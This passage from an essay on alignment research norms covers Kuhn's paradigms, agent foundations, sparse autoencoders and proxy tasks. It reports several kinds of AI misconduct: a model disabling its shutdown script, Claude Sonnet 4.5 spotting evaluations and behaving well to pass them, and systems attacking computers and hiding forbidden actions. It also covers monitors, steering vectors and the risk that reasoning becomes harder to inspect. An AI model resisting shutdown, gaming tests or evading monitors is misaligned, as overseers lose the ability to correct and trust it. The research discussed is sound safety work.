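### What Kuhn's account recommends

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agency, has set out norms for making that judgement. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he writes that the most common mistake among newcomers is to have no model of the main bottlenecks or of how their work would relieve one. He advises them to start with Hamming's question about the most important problems, then write at length about their assumptions, explaining why they chose the problem, why their tools look promising and what success would look like. He also advises theorists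 to sketch possible experiments and experimenters to sketch the theory behind theirs.

Wentworth also warns that once someone has chosen a strategy, no later argument will make the choice more correct, so it is more useful to write down the reasoning that actually led to it. He thinks clear answers to Hamming's question are nearly enough to win a grant but says they aren't necessary, so even he doesn't quite hold that every researcher must have an explicit model.

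Wentworth quotes Kuhn's passage on the rival schools of optics before Newton to support all this writing, because he thinks discussion between schools is a necessary step towards a paradigm. Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, thinks Wentworth has misread Kuhn. On Kwa's reading, one school wins by solving a few problems that everyone already considers acute, and the schools don't reach a paradigm by explaining their assumptions to one another until they settle on an average. Kwa advises researchers to find out which problems the other schools consider important, then use their own methods to solve them. He lists five people whose schools researchers should try to impress, including Nate Soares of MIRI, Paul Christiano and Jan Leike.

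Kuhn's text supports Kwa on the main point. The claim about acute problems appears almost word for word in the book, and in a later chapter Kuhn says that pre-paradigm debates over methods and standards "serve rather to define schools than to produce agreement". He describes the arguments in the optics books as a symptom of the field's condition. Franklin won over the electricians by explaining the Leyden jar.

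But the jar is also a problem for Kwa's advice. Nobody could have put it on a list of important problems in 1735, because it didn't exist until one school tried to bottle electricity. Franklin's explanation counted as a solution only for people who accepted action at a distance, which somebody had to argue for. Kwa allows for some of this, adding in a note that researchers must first develop their own approach by solving some problems with it.

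His advice also assumes that the schools agree on at least some problems. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a page from a research group in agent foundations, supports this assumption, describing the field as lacking agreed concepts but having a generally agreed cluster of problems. A commenter on Wentworth's later essay *The Field of AI Alignment* disagrees, pointing out that theorists' lists of the core hard problems all differ, and that Christiano published 27 disagreements with a list by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Both may be right, since people can agree that an AI system could deceive its overseers and still disagree about which part of preventing this is hard. Kwa's strategy requires agreement about which part is hard, because the other schools have to recognise the solution when they see it. Logical induction solved a problem that philosophers of probability had recognised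 for decades, but most of Kwa's five schools probably wouldn't have asked for it.

### Substitutes for experiment

Adam Shimi, who has studied how alignment researchers produce knowledge, compares them to people trying to cure a disease that hasn't appeared yet, who can't test drugs on patients but can study similar diseases. He argues that scientific methods lose their usual guarantees here because results from present systems apply to future ones only by analogy, but he doesn't conclude that experiments are useless. He wants researchers to borrow methods from any field and to state what each can establish.

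One of his examples is the argument that most goals would give a capable AI system a reason to acquire resources and protect itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it, and Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version for simplified environments. They take any goal, shuffle which outcomes it rewards, and show that under certain symmetries most of the shuffled goals favour seeking power.

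Shimi compares this to a puzzle about the simplex algorithm, which people use to allocate resources. The algorithm is very slow on the worst inputs but fast in practice. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that the slow inputs are so rare that a little random noise gets rid of them. Goals that give no reason to seek power are similarly rare in Turner's result. The comparison makes it easier to see how the argument could fail. Developers don't pick goals at random, and if their methods aim at the rare safe ones, the proof has little bearing on the systems they build. Researchers can use this kind of analysis to catch a conclusion that goes further than its argument, but they have to examine trained systems to find out which goals training produces.

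Paul Christiano, who used to lead the alignment team at OpenAI, proposes an algorithm for training a safe AI system and then looks for any plausible story in which the algorithm produces a system that deliberately deceives people. If he finds one, he changes the algorithm and tries again. In 2021 he illustrated this method with a series of proposals.

He began with a system that predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People watch the predicted video and rate it, and the system picks plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras and makes them show a pleasant fiction, which gets a higher rating than any real outcome could.

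Christiano's next proposal gave the raters AI assistants to point out what they had missed. This fails if the system's model of the world comes from a search too large to divide into pieces that assistants could check. He then considered searching only for models that people can understand. As a counterexample, he imagined a system that simulates the world atom by atom, which would let people predict the video without learning whether anyone had hacked the cameras. This counterexample turned out to be impossible, because a computer can't simulate in full detail a world that contains the computer, but a less extreme version still defeated the proposal.

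This method can catch a flawed algorithm before anyone spends money building it, but only if someone can think of a case where it fails. It may also reject algorithms that would have worked, because the systems in the stories are much simpler than real neural networks, as Christiano acknowledges. One commenter complained that every proposal could be rejected on the grounds that nobody fully controls what an algorithm learns. Christiano answered that he wanted a description of how something bad happens, which rules out such a general worry. Even so, careful people could disagree about whether a story is plausible.

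Christiano thought there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding an algorithm for which nobody could tell such a story. He was encouraged by cryptography, where researchers began with informal stories about how an eavesdropper might learn a secret and gradually turned them into exact definitions, although cryptographers had real codes to break. He wanted experimental work in parallel, and gave about even odds that no big theoretical insight would come and only experiments would matter.

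All these checks are meant to find mistakes in how a researcher has tackled a problem. A researcher can pass them all while working on the wrong problem, and by 2024 Wentworth thought most of the field was doing that.

### The charge of searching under the streetlight

Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment*, published in December 2024 as a postmortem, opens with the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth says he had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and speed up. He thinks it has partly done so, but around problems that are easy to make progress on rather than the ones humanity must solve to survive.

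He explains this mainly by selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with its sensors. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves into policy. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

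A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one, and each year 60 per cent of those on the hard problem give up, against 10 per cent on the easy one. After three years, about 3 people are left on the hard problem and 36 on the easy one, even if nobody made a bad decision. Wentworth grants that the result would be the same whether the easy problem were worthless or vital. His selection model can therefore explain why a field drifts towards easy work, but it gives no reason to think that work is wrong. For that, he refers readers to earlier essays and says that persuading them is not his aim here.

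Wentworth also thinks that when newcomers glimpse the hard part and see no way in, they flinch, turn to something easier and justify it afterwards. He blames recruitment through student clubs and would prefer a separate community of people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. The recruitment claim is at least partly wrong, since a commenter familiar with MATS, a training programme for new researchers, reported that only about a fifth of its recent participants had been undergraduates.

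Other replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* addressed its central charge. Leo Gao compared Wentworth to the language researchers who for years dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that missed the essence of language. Wentworth partly conceded the point. He said it was normal for most work to be poor, but he objected that the poor work was what spread. He judges work by whether it would still be relevant once someone had solved the rest of the problem and changed much else along the way. He agreed that the study of what happens inside neural networks might pass this test if the field had about ten times as long as he expected.

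The commenter who noted that theorists' lists differ also thought that perseveration had done about as much harm as streetlighting. People who are sure they have found the hard part can spend years on a doomed approach or an irrelevant problem, and many prominent agendas of 2018 had since made little progress. This reply seems to me the most damaging, because we would expect this pattern if researchers followed Wentworth's norms and most of their models were wrong.

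Another critic called agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and thought alignment researchers had waited far too long to experiment on real models. The critic objected, for instance, to theories that give an agent infinite computing power. A defender replied that every technical field uses such idealisations, including machine learning, where a standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function ignores how much computation this takes. The defender is right that idealising is legitimate. Thomson's absolute temperature scale also depended on an engine that nobody could build, but Thomson and Joule then measured how far real gases departed from the ideal and corrected for it. Nobody has yet found a correction that connects a logical inductor to a working AI system.

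Someone else argued that feedback was not missing, because people can tell whether ideas make sense if they think hard enough. Every school of optics before Newton could have said the same about its own ideas, even though the schools disagreed with each other.

The most practical suggestion was for researchers to write up their failures. If Alice leaves without publishing, the next person to try her problem will lose the same few months, and everyone else sees only Bob's results. Psychologists faced a similar distortion and changed their journals to reduce it. Alignment researchers already publish much of their work on forums with no rule against negative results, so they could adopt this norm without agreeing on anything else.

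LessWrong's users were still divided over the essay when they later reviewed the best posts of 2024. One reviewer marked it down and said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. Another found it insightful but questioned its premise, arguing that people with well-developed taste can do excellent alignment work by following their curiosity, and that it may be counterproductive to see the field as aimed at one given problem rather than at deep scientific understanding. If that is right, agent foundations could have the norms of an ordinary science, though it would still need some way to tell good taste from bad.

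### What became of the programme

MIRI had moved away from agent foundations well before the postmortem. Between 2017 and 2020 it put most of its effort into research that relied more on engineering. MIRI (2024) reports that it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned in 2023 to governance research and warning the public. It then made policy and communications its priority because it thought they were the most promising way to serve its mission. In mid-2024 MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated the team, and that more than a month later he was still looking for money.

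An institute that changes strategy because it sees a better use of its time hasn't shown that its earlier research was mistaken. Even people close to MIRI's research disagree about its value. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), an employee speaking personally called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. In the replies to Wentworth, a researcher whom MIRI had once supported credited it with important progress but thought it had engaged too little with earlier work in other fields and had become something of an echo chamber. When MIRI then seemed to admit defeat, many people who had deferred to it about which problems mattered concluded that every approach of that kind was doomed, apparently deferring to it again.

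The work has continued in smaller groups. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, described research on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to learn and decide when the world is too complicated for any of one's hypotheses to describe fully. That research was becoming independent of ALTER, and its supporters hoped for funding from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The ILIAD conference has brought theorists together, and Wentworth praised it as a place where people were making progress on the hard problems. One of its organisers replied with a parody of his essay. In 2025 Dovetail was still describing many of its research problems as a search for definitions, much as MIRI's researchers might have a decade earlier.

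By 2026 some people doubted that anyone needed the answers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job the previous December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expected current methods to be enough. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer itself considers some of the biggest problems far from solved. Others accept that the conceptual problems remain but expect to hand them to AI systems.

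## Mechanistic interpretability and the turn to proxy tasks

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks. Unlike the theorists of agency, who had nothing to measure, its researchers can record every number inside a network, change any of them and run the network again. For a few years they also had scores that kept improving, but in 2025 one of the leading teams concluded that it had learned very little from those scores.

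A neural network turns its input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer combines numbers from earlier layers, according to a set of weights, to produce new numbers called activations. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights, so a developer can read all of them and still not know why the network gave a particular answer. Interpretability researchers hope to find out, partly because a system's outputs might not reveal that it was deceiving people. The most ambitious wanted to reverse-engineer whole networks, as a programmer might recover the source code of a compiled program.

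### Whether the field ever lacked a paradigm

People in the field often call mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey, a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that it never was. He says the field took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older attempt to explain thought through networks of simple units.

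The borrowed concepts include the ideas that a network represents things and that it can spread one representation over many neurons. Researchers also use methods similar to those of neuroscience. To learn what a neuron does, they look for the inputs that excite it most, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did in 1959. To learn whether a part matters, they switch it off, as neuroscientists do by cooling or burning a piece of brain. The standards for a good result also match. In 2005 neuroscientists reported a neuron that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2021 AI researchers reported an artificial neuron that responded to Donald Trump.

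Sharkey divides the field's history into two waves, each with a small paradigm. During the first, from about 2012 to 2021, some machine-learning researchers doubted that trained networks contained any structure a person could understand, so finding some was a contribution in itself. Researchers found plenty, but they also found neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which was a serious problem for explaining a network one neuron at a time. Neuroscientists had known of such neurons since perhaps 1998, and Sharkey thinks the first wave ran into a crisis because it had failed to borrow this part of neuroscience's paradigm.

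The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues studied the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several features. Researchers soon had a tool for separating the features, the sparse autoencoder, which also descends from a technique in neuroscience.

By 2025 Sharkey saw a second crisis. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature. A small dictionary of learned features missed some concepts, and a larger one broke others into pieces. Some features seemed to need several dimensions, and nobody could say where such a feature ended. Sharkey's candidate for a third wave splits up the network's weights instead of its activations. It looks for simple components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the network uses for any one input. He says the method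 isn't yet robust enough to count as a new wave. The researcher Adam Shai rewrote part of Sharkey's case with "activations" in place of "parameters" to show how much the proposal still resembled the second wave.

Sharkey concedes that someone who sees the field as part of machine learning could validly call it pre-paradigmatic, since it is still establishing agreed facts and practices there. One commenter with a background in neuroscience thought some of the parallels were superficial, because scientists in every field turn things up or down to see what happens. Another pointed to a 2017 paper by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who applied standard neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, but the methods failed to produce a satisfactory explanation of it. A field could therefore inherit a full set of methods and standards that still fail to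 answer its questions.

The commenter TsviBT asked what word Sharkey would use instead for a field with "no remotely satisfactory paradigm" for the parts that really matter, and suggested "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". Someone replied that it would be simpler to say the field lacks good paradigms. TsviBT wanted a single term because fields in this condition have enough in common to affect how people should work in them.

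TsviBT's version is more useful than Sharkey's for choosing research norms. Kuhn came to think that every scientific community has a paradigm of some kind, so we learn little from finding one in interpretability. It matters more whether solving the paradigm's puzzles leads to further progress. When Shai asked what followed for a typical researcher, Sharkey wasn't sure that the question was "very action-relevant". The history of sparse autoencoders suggests that it is, because they gave the field a clear puzzle of the kind Kuhn associated with normal science, and many people worked on it before anyone checked how useful a solution would be.

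### Sparse autoencoders and their scores

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. It learns the dictionary from the activations alone, without concept labels.

Let *x* be the list of *n* activations at some point in the network, and let the dictionary hold *M* features, where *M* is usually much larger than *n*. For each input the autoencoder computes a strength *fᵢ* for every feature, most of them zero, and adds up

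*x̂* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ dᵢ*.

Here *dᵢ* is the direction in the space of activations that belongs to feature *i*, and *b* is a fixed offset. Designs differ in detail, but a typical one adjusts its directions and strengths during training to minimise the average of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of features with *fᵢ* above zero).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and *λ* sets the balance between the two.

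Suppose there are only two activations, with the values (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild these values exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. The penalty is lower for the third, which uses one feature instead of two. If the network has a single concept in that direction, the autoencoder has found it. But if the network was combining two concepts that often occur together, the autoencoder has learned a feature that the network doesn't use. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so it can't show which one is true.

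Researchers compared designs on sparsity and reconstruction. They measured sparsity by the average number of active features, known as L0. To measure reconstruction, they often replaced *x* with *x̂* in the network and checked how much worse the network predicted text. If the network's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when they delete the activations, and is 2.4 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered (10.0 − 2.4) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 95 per cent, of the performance lost by deletion. They considered a design better if it recovered more at the same L0.

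Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this problem and produced several designs with better scores. The team had taken up sparse autoencoders hoping to get a readable version of any activation. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) admit that they learned little either way about that hope in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 paper that made the method popular. They write that an error of zero would have been fantastic but was never likely, and that they could not infer from a lower error what the autoencoder could do.

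L0 was also flawed, because it is the sum of the features' firing frequencies and does not measure how the firing is distributed among them. A dictionary of 1,000 features has an L0 of 50 if every feature fires on 5 per cent of words, or if 50 features fire on every word and the other 950 never fire. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from the same team, found that common designs do develop features that fire very often and frequently make no sense to a human reader. Changing the penalty removed most of these, and the features that fired became, if anything, slightly easier to interpret. But the improved autoencoder scored slightly worse on the usual comparison of reconstruction at a fixed L0.

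*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested the scores on artificial data whose true features the experimenters had chosen. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Sparse autoencoders also fail a version of Regnault's comparability test, since two trained on the same activations can produce different features merely because their dictionaries differ in size.

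### A test on a practical task

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with the hard problems of AI safety, they should already let people do something new. They therefore chose the task of detecting whether a user's request to a chatbot has a harmful purpose, which anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available Google model.

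The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, sums the results and flags the request if the total is high enough. A probe with thousands of weights can easily pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. Smith and colleagues predicted that a probe limited to a few autoencoder features would do better on unfamiliar requests, because it would have to rely on the concepts that mattered most.

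They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and held back 1,014 of the same kind. Another 3,850 came from different collections. Some of the harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to stop a model from refusing, and the jailbreaks in the set of 3,850 had not appeared in training. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model just to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

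Each probe's score was the probability that it would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 meant guessing and 1 was perfect. The linear probe was almost perfect everywhere. No single autoencoder feature could separate even the training examples. With about 20 features, the sparse probe fit the familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to beat the linear probe. Training the autoencoder further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap.

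Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction *x̂* instead of *x*, which shows how much useful information the autoencoder throws away.

| Prompts | Linear probe on the activations | Loss from using the original autoencoder's reconstruction | Loss after further training on chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| Same kind, held back | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
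| Unfamiliar | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

The missing information made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones the original autoencoder's loss was more than twenty times as large. No one could have detected this problem from its average reconstruction error.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of prompts responded to question marks, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set only instructions. The team removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) could find such flaws with simpler methods, and across a wide range of datasets they found no consistent gain from adding autoencoders to the other tools. Their post *Takeaways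 From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

Smith and colleagues admitted that one failed test is hard to interpret. Harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have lost to a linear probe. Or their autoencoder may have missed the right concepts, which better training could fix. In hindsight, they were no longer sure that even the best possible autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Psychologists have the same problem when a series of loose assumptions connects their theory to their experiment. The team found the accumulated results more persuasive. Other groups had found autoencoders disappointing for steering models and for making them forget things, and the team reasoned that if the method were a great advance, it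 should not have been so hard to find tasks where it outperformed other methods. The team stopped prioritizing basic research on autoencoders but kept them for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

### The process of December 2025

By December 2025 the team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. It wanted to judge all its work by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that nobody can test yet. Nanda and colleagues recommend these steps for a focused project.

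1. State a theory of change. For example, developers need to be able to tell how well aligned future models are.
2. Choose an intermediate goal on the way there, which the team calls a North Star. Here it is to stop models from behaving differently when someone is testing them.
3. Find a proxy task that a researcher can attempt now, such as taking a present model that behaves differently under test and suppressing the difference.
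4. Try the simplest methods first, including rewording the prompt and reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a new method only if these fail.

Curiosity can drive a project instead. The researcher starts with something that looks important from several points of view, such as deceptive behaviour in a model people use, and explores freely for a fixed period. The team aims for two weeks. The researcher then looks for a proxy task that would confirm the insight, which can be as simple as a prediction that a certain change to the prompt will alter the model's behaviour. A researcher who can't find one should move on, or extend the period once at most.

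The team's own study of a model that resisted being switched off shows why it starts with simple methods. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of mathematics problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was treating the unfinished problems as the more important instruction. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. The explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

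The main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On the company's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0 per cent. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested. They then subtracted a multiple of this direction, known as a steering vector, from the activations while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and the measured rate of misalignment rose to about 8 per cent.

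Neither number is the true rate. The steering vector may also carry concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it caused some of the misbehaviour the team measured. Nanda and colleagues don't think this happened but think it is important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without leading it to misbehave, so the result also depends on the choice of vector. Still, the experiment gave Anthropic good reason to distrust the 0 per cent figure. Sparse autoencoders also disappointed again, doing no better than one pair of prompts at a task the DeepMind team would have expected them to make easier.

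The essay opens with this example, but it fits the recommended process less well than that placement implies. The work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Lindsey's team generally follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour, and it finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before that. A target would have been harmful in this case, because searching for the vector that produced the most misbehaviour would have taught researchers nothing about how often the model misbehaves. Nanda and colleagues report all this themselves. They think Lindsey's team can do without the limits they recommend because it has excellent judgement and is among the first to look inside each new model, where almost any search finds something.

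The process requires less of each researcher than the argument for different norms does. Someone has to supply a theory of change, but the DeepMind team doesn't derive every project from first principles. It periodically thinks about strategy, identifies a few promising areas and then looks for projects within them. Nanda and colleagues hold everyone to the objective test, but they say that people who simply want to understand networks need a theory of change less.

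### When success on the proxy misleads

Reconstruction error was itself a proxy, so calling something a proxy task doesn't make it a reliable measure. Nanda and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. In their example, a lie detector might catch only models that write "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such confessions but miss any model that deceived people strategically.

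The team's main safeguard is to ask, before starting, whether success on the task would really make them believe they had come closer to the intermediate goal. Even tasks that pass this test can have gaps. In one study the team admires, Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. They had access to the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so some of them could succeed with little more than a clever text search. Researchers can't count on finding such documents when a model has a real hidden goal.

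Researchers also disagree about which present systems make good stand-ins for future ones. One commenter favoured models deliberately altered to resemble future systems. For example, forcing a present model to begin its answer with words such as "my secret is" works well at extracting secrets, but a more capable model might recognise the technique. Researchers could train a present model to recognise it and test whether the method still works. The DeepMind team replied that this is a good way to test a specific prediction, but that they prefer unaltered models for open-ended exploration because an artificial model may have quirks that don't generalise.

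When every available proxy is poor, Nanda and colleagues usually recommend waiting until models improve. They give the example of detecting deception in a model that reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Waiting is sensible if such models go through a stage in which their deceptions are visible and fairly harmless. If they don't, researchers who wait will have no time left to develop a method.

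### Newton, Darwin and theories of change

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, objected to this whole way of reasoning. He expects that asking about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. In what he called a provocative version of the claim, he asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin considering only plans that would pay off within a decade, and trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them.

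If Ngo is right, demanding an explicit model of why a problem matters filters out the best work. His examples, Newton and Darwin, are imperfect evidence, since we remember them because they succeeded and have forgotten most of the people who followed their curiosity for twenty years and found nothing. Both men could also check their ideas against the world long before anyone knew what the ideas were good for. Newton, for example, could calculate an orbit and compare it with astronomers' records. So the examples count against requiring a theory of change in advance, but they give no reason to drop the objective test.

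Nanda and colleagues had answered a similar objection in an appendix to their essay. They agree that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and say that their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. Their recommendation is for the next researcher who has to choose, because many researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work for the enjoyment of it and the field probably has more than it needs. The appendix also describes the two weeks as a progress check, after which someone with a good lead can carry on. The main text allows only one extension, which would not have been enough for Darwin.

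Ngo had also complained that much of AI safety had adopted a "marginalist" mindset and that everyone seemed to have given up on solving alignment. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from marginalist approaches, and that many people sincerely think such approaches can reduce the risk a lot. He listed several that could prevent a catastrophe, including monitoring a model's written reasoning, though perhaps no one could know beforehand that they would work. Another participant agreed, expecting nothing to "solve" alignment but thinking a large reduction in risk was possible.

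Ngo then regretted the word "marginalist" and separated three kinds of work: work that mainly produces evidence to persuade politicians, engineering that makes models better aligned, and science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He wanted more of the science, partly because people would know in advance whether it had worked. Agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability were nearly the only parts of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him, and he feared that pragmatic interpretability would drift towards engineering and then towards persuasion. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science. He also thought that any group in AI safety, including the scientists, had at least a 10 per cent chance of making things worse, so he couldn't see what Ngo's standard of reliability was meant to pick out.

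Another commenter asked whether curiosity about intelligence had created the danger from AI. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had been trying to understand thinking, and that the field set this aside when deep learning let it pursue measurable scores. He conceded that such a story is easy to construct in hindsight.

Ngo and Shah disagree most about whether it is enough to reduce the risk without knowing in advance that a method will work. Proxy tasks can't provide that knowledge, because the system that matters doesn't exist when researchers run the test. Ngo is right to want it, especially if a first failure could leave no chance to try again. But he has no example of AI safety work that provides it either, and a researcher who follows Shah can at least find out now that a method fails on current models. Since Nanda and colleagues also want part of the field to do undirected research,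 the practical disagreement is about how many people should do each kind. A funder or team lead can decide that without making every researcher follow the same rule.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after the DeepMind announcement, the other leading team, at Anthropic, described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main focus had been a long-term plan to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact, but that a complete account had proved difficult. Over the previous year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing models' thinking at other levels of detail.

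Lindsey begins with new demands on interpretability, whereas the DeepMind team had stressed its disappointment with the old approach. People currently catch many problems by reading what a model writes while it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, monitors will have to inspect the models' activations directly.

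Investigations of AI misbehaviour also create demand for interpretability. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Lindsey's team now helps to work out why. These problems already matter, so researchers don't have to guess which present behaviour resembles a future danger. If an investigator suspects that some detail of the situation led a model to act as it did, they can often remove that detail, run the model again and see what changes.

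The tools have changed too. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presented a way to turn activations into ordinary text. The company said it had learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders, but that they "don't speak for themselves", because researchers still had to interpret their complicated output. By December, such translation tools were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. Because a fluent sentence about what a model is thinking is easier to believe than a list of features, it is even more important to test the translation against what the model does next. Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

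## Training fellowships and whether newcomers need their own model of the risk

A researcher who joins a big interpretability team can work on problems that senior colleagues have already judged worth solving. Most newcomers to AI safety are not yet on such a team. Many enter the field through fellowships of roughly two to three months, in which they carry out a small research project under a mentor and try to show that they are worth hiring. Fellows who spend time working out why AI is dangerous have less time for the project.

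### What fellows can and can't explain

Fellowships differ in how much they expect of people at the start. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* places ERA, LASR, Pivotal and GovAI among the programmes that offer a first real project, and MATS and Anthropic's fellowship at a more competitive stage. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, but someone who reviewed the field's hiring documents in April 2026 expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete a fellowship that year. In a separate check of more than 600 fellows and alumni, about a fifth had done at least one other fellowship, so some people train for much longer than ten weeks.

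The argument that AI safety researchers can't work like chemists grew out of about 75 one-to-one conversations with fellows at ERA, IAPS, GovAI, LASR and Pivotal. The conversations mixed career advice, research feedback and casual talk, and some turned to questions such as how hard alignment is. The person who held them came away believing that a large share of fellows could not explain one threat model step by step, predict what a leading researcher would say about a new question, or write down their own threat model and notice where they were relying on other people.

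This is weak evidence for a claim about the whole field. Nobody tested the fellows or scored their answers. The author admits to projecting, had met fewer technical researchers than governance fellows, and holds the view more firmly about governance. People who want to talk about their careers may also be less sure of themselves than other fellows. Even a random sample of 75 would leave a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points, and the author gives no percentage. The conversations also can't show that fellows without a threat model did worse research. Testing that would require collecting written threat models at the start of a fellowship, having strangers grade them, and checking a few years later whether the grades predicted the quality of the fellows' research.

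The author's explanation of the problem is more convincing than the estimate of its size, because it depends on features of fellowships that others can check. Fellowships last eight to twelve weeks, which is barely long enough to get a project going. Mentors usually want help with their own agenda, so a fellow who spends three weeks doubting that agenda looks like a poor mentee. A finished paper helps a job application more than a subtler understanding of alignment, which is hard to put on a CV. Fellows on a selective programme about the dangers of AI may also be embarrassed to admit that they don't see where the danger comes from, so the most confused are the least likely to say so.

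The author suggests three exercises. The first is to write an argument that AI threatens human survival without looking anything up. The argument will stall where the fellow has been relying on other people's assumptions. The second is to spend about five hours a week reading one researcher with a lot of public writing, such as Christiano or Ngo, until the fellow can predict what that person would say about a new question and why. The third is to work toward explaining one threat model to an intelligent outsider by the end of the fellowship, without appealing to anybody's reputation.

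The author raises the objection that understanding may come from doing research with good mentors and hitting dead ends, in which case the fellows are already doing the right thing. The author thinks this is partly true, and would rather have a fellowship that pushes people to finish papers than one that leaves thirty people deeply confused and without papers.

One reader replied with a complete threat model, a few lines long, and saw nothing deep or confusing in it. The reader argued that if people build something that is smarter than any human, pursues goals, learns from experience and is easy to copy, they will lose control of it and can at best hope to be kept as pets. For choosing research, the theory of change matters more than the threat model. A fellow could learn this threat model in an afternoon and still not know which project to choose, since its main implication is that people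 shouldn't build such a thing.

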